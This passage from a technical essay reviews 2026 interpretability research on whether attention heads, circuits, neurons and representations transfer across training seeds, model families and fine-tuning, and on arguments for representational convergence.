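Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether models with the same architecture and training data learn the same attention heads when trained from different seeds. They trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models, using 50 seeds for each variant with 2 to 8 layers and 5 seeds for each variant with 12 layers. Attention patterns, unlike activations, can be compared directly across models because each pattern is a token-by-token table. For each head, they found the most similar pattern in the same layer of every other seed's model and averaged the similarities.

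In an eight-layer model, average head stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the gap grew with depth and with longer prompts. Adding weight decay made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models, with almost no loss in performance. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, though the correlations were small and noisy. Circuits that depend on middle-layer heads are therefore the least likely to reappear in another training run.

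Part of the dip may come from how they matched heads. They also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. A head that resembles its neighbours is more likely to have a close match in another seed, whether or not the two do the same job.

They also compared the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and found it more stable than the heads. They offer this as a reason that models with different heads give similar outputs. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads by the similarity of their attention patterns, so the two numbers aren't on a common scale. CKA can also miss directions along which activations vary little.

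#### Different parts, same computation

Two circuits can also have different parts but perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to produce the next word. They varied only how common the words were. An automated method found each circuit by removing connections that barely affected the output. Five sets of words, three repetitions and five models gave 75 circuits. They compared circuits only within the same model, so the comparisons concern different inputs rather than different networks.

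Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits for the same kind of word when only the random draw of examples changed. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.385 between circuits for the same kind of word and 0.366 between circuits for different kinds. Only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three repetitions.

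Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. A circuit found in one repetition was about as accurate on another repetition's examples as on its own. Connections that appeared for only one kind of word improved accuracy on the other kinds by 81% to 97% as much. In the four larger models, they also replaced the activations at the last token of one input with those from an input made of more common or rarer words. The output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time.

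To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly found separate circuits in these models. They would have missed finer specialisation, at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

Counting shared parts would therefore be a misleading way to compare two models. If two searches of one model share only a quarter of their connections, a similarly low overlap between two models is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. The better test is to swap activations between the models, translating them from one model to the other. *Plato's Key* did roughly this for one step of factual recall.

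The result doesn't mean that every difference between circuits is an artefact. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers varied the form of tasks such as arithmetic or identifying who receives something in a sentence, then tested each circuit on the other versions. Of 136 pairs, 43 carried over in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. The average overlap was nearly the same for pairs that worked both ways (a median of 0.54) and pairs that worked one way (0.55). An explanation can therefore fail to carry over to a rephrased task even within the same model.

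A circuit can pass the usual checks and still be wrong as an explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons also reduced this preference on rephrased and entirely new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons supplied a constant that later layers rely on, rather than knowledge about capitals.

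In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three small models from different families two-step questions such as "who is the rival of the main character of this film?" Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question made most answers switch to the first-step answer, for example from Scar to Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 neurons together switched the answer, two groups with no neuron in common could each do so alone. All three models therefore have neurons that can produce this switch, but different groups of neurons can do it even within one model.

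#### Is the difference only a rotation?

McCann proposes a much simpler account, in which independently trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. If that were the only difference, one matrix would translate every finding from one model to another.

The evidence comes from a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, and from nine seeds of Pythia-70m. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed and applied it to the activations of another. In most layers, the autoencoder reconstructed those activations worse than a constant guess. After a Procrustes rotation to align the two seeds, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance in Pythia.

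The rotations were as large as random ones. For a rotation R in d dimensions, ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (the sum of R's diagonal entries), and that sum is close to zero for a random rotation. With 512 dimensions, a random rotation's distance from the identity should be √1,024 = 32.00, and McCann measured 31.99. Reordering the units brought the seeds no closer together than it would if the rotations between them were random, which is further evidence against Trask's claim that networks share nearly all their neurons.

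These results support a shared arrangement of activations, but the reconstruction test is weak. In the bracket model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations also scored 0.94 to 0.98, so high reconstruction after rotation may show only that the activations have a similar mean and covariance. A stricter test checks whether the same features are active on the same text. In Pythia, the average correlation across seeds rose from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which is an improvement but still far from a match.

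The rotation account is hard to reconcile with McCann's finding that the autoencoders' feature directions matched across Pythia seeds with an average cosine above 0.9 before any rotation. If the seeds differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and kept some of that resemblance, in which case we can learn little about the models from the matches.

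The most relevant test for explanations failed. McCann measured how much each of the bracket model's ten components contributes to its performance, then used those figures to predict the effects of removing components from models trained from other seeds. The models' outputs were almost identical, but even after aligning the weights as well as possible, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69. So even on a toy task, models with the same outputs, and activations that are nearly rotations of each other, may differ in causal organisation. McCann says the open test is on models with more than 10 billion parameters. For factual recall, the rotations in *Plato's Key* have already worked fairly well between models of up to 27 billion parameters, though they transferred activations rather than explanations.

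### Findings that have to survive more training

Developers keep training models after researchers have tested them, so a finding about a model has to carry over to its fine-tuned version. Two models that match in every test today may diverge after further training.

Ger and Barak, at the Technion, showed this in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (2026). According to the Hebrew news report *Learning in Neural Networks Reveals Hidden Structure* (Blizovsky, 2026), the organisers of NeurIPS 2026 chose the paper as one of 112 oral presentations from 30,709 submissions.

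Two networks can compute the same function but learn at different speeds. For example, a network with two weights might output a × b × x. With a = b = 1 or with a = 10 and b = 0.1, the output is always x, so no test of behaviour can distinguish the two networks. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other, so a small training step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 in the first network and 100.01 in the second, which means the second initially learns about fifty times as fast.

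Ger and Barak studied recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves over time. In the simplest version, four lists of weights determine everything: one for the input, two for the feedback and one for the output. Only four dot products between these lists affect what the network does. Six other quantities, including the length of each list, affect how it learns. They built two networks that matched on the first four and differed in the rest. The networks had the same activity and outputs, even with noise added to the input, but when both trained on the same new task, only one stalled for a while.

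The hidden quantities can also depend on what a network learned earlier. In a nonlinear version, Ger and Barak trained pairs of identical networks on different tasks and then on a common final task. Once they added a little noise, a classifier could no longer identify a network's first task from the quantities that control behaviour, but it could still do so from the hidden ones. This doesn't happen in every network, since a linear network trained in very small steps returned exactly to its earlier state after a detour through another task.

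The result shows that neither prediction agreement nor a comparison of activations can establish whether two models will respond alike to fine-tuning. But these networks are far simpler than language models, and the result doesn't show how often two real models with equal safety scores would respond differently. The direct test is to fine-tune copies of both models in the same way and repeat the safety evaluation. Probes seem to withstand further training better than this result might suggest, since those in the distillation study stayed accurate after a substantial amount of it.

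### Will capable models converge enough?

Many researchers expect much of this testing to become unnecessary. Their argument starts from the data. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* sets out a version by Huh and colleagues for models that learn by pulling together things that occur together. In the ideal case, the dot product of two items' representations approaches

log( P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ) + a constant

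Two items that each appear 1% of the time, and together 0.1% of the time, get a value of log 10, or about 2.3. This value is a property of the world rather than the model. If pictures and captions both recorded the world without loss, a vision model and a language model would approach the same table of similarities. Two representations with the same table can differ only by a rotation. McCann's results are what we would expect if this view is right.

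The evidence on mechanisms also offers some support for this view. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites work that found similar algorithms across model sizes and stages of training, even when the components differ, and some similarity between Transformers and Mamba, an architecture without attention. Trott found that the timing of 1-back heads matched more closely between larger models. If circuits in one model can look different while computing the same thing, studies that compare parts have probably understated how much models share. Someone who holds this view can accept that transfer sometimes fails and attribute the failures to the translation, an explanation the work on coverage often supports.

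The opposing view is that sameness is always relative to a purpose. Every measure treats some differences as irrelevant, and a difference that is irrelevant to a monitor, such as an unused direction or a second copy of a component, may decide what happens when someone intervenes. On this view, a claim that two models have converged is incomplete unless it states the purpose. The same essay gives an example from *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Koepke and colleagues, in which vision and language models shared about 13.5% of nearest neighbours on 1,024 captioned images but only about 0.1% on 15 million. With few candidates, two sensible models tend to pick the same neighbour because there is no good alternative. However, agreement between two vision models or two language models stayed stable as the number of images grew, so this is weak evidence against transfer between language models.

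*Convergence Without Understanding* found that CKA was high before the models' decision layers and low after them. On that basis, it expects findings about how models process input, such as induction heads and factual recall, to carry over, and findings about reasoning circuits not to. The division is plausible, but CKA is weak evidence for it because CKA doesn't measure causal organisation. The paper's experiments on single heads are more relevant. Changing the most influential head altered 43% to 63% of answers in models with standard attention, but at most 20% in models where groups of heads share some of their weights. An explanation centred on one critical head may therefore not carry over to a model with the other design.

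Testing each transfer matters more for safety than for most other purposes. The argument for convergence applies best to patterns that are common in the data, because training constrains those most. Safety findings often concern rare requests, unusual behaviour and small directions in the activations, where two models can differ with little increase in training loss. For example, the misalignment direction helped one copy of Olmo and harmed another, even though the two copies had the same weights until their final fine-tuning.

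Testing also takes little work in most of the cases above. A few hundred labelled examples from the new model are enough for a rough check of a probe, and steering needs only a run with suitable controls. Circuits are the exception, because checking one in a large model can take nearly as much work as finding it. Researchers who can't do that check have to rely on convergence, and this is most justified when the mechanism is common, simple and useful for predicting ordinary text, as induction heads are.
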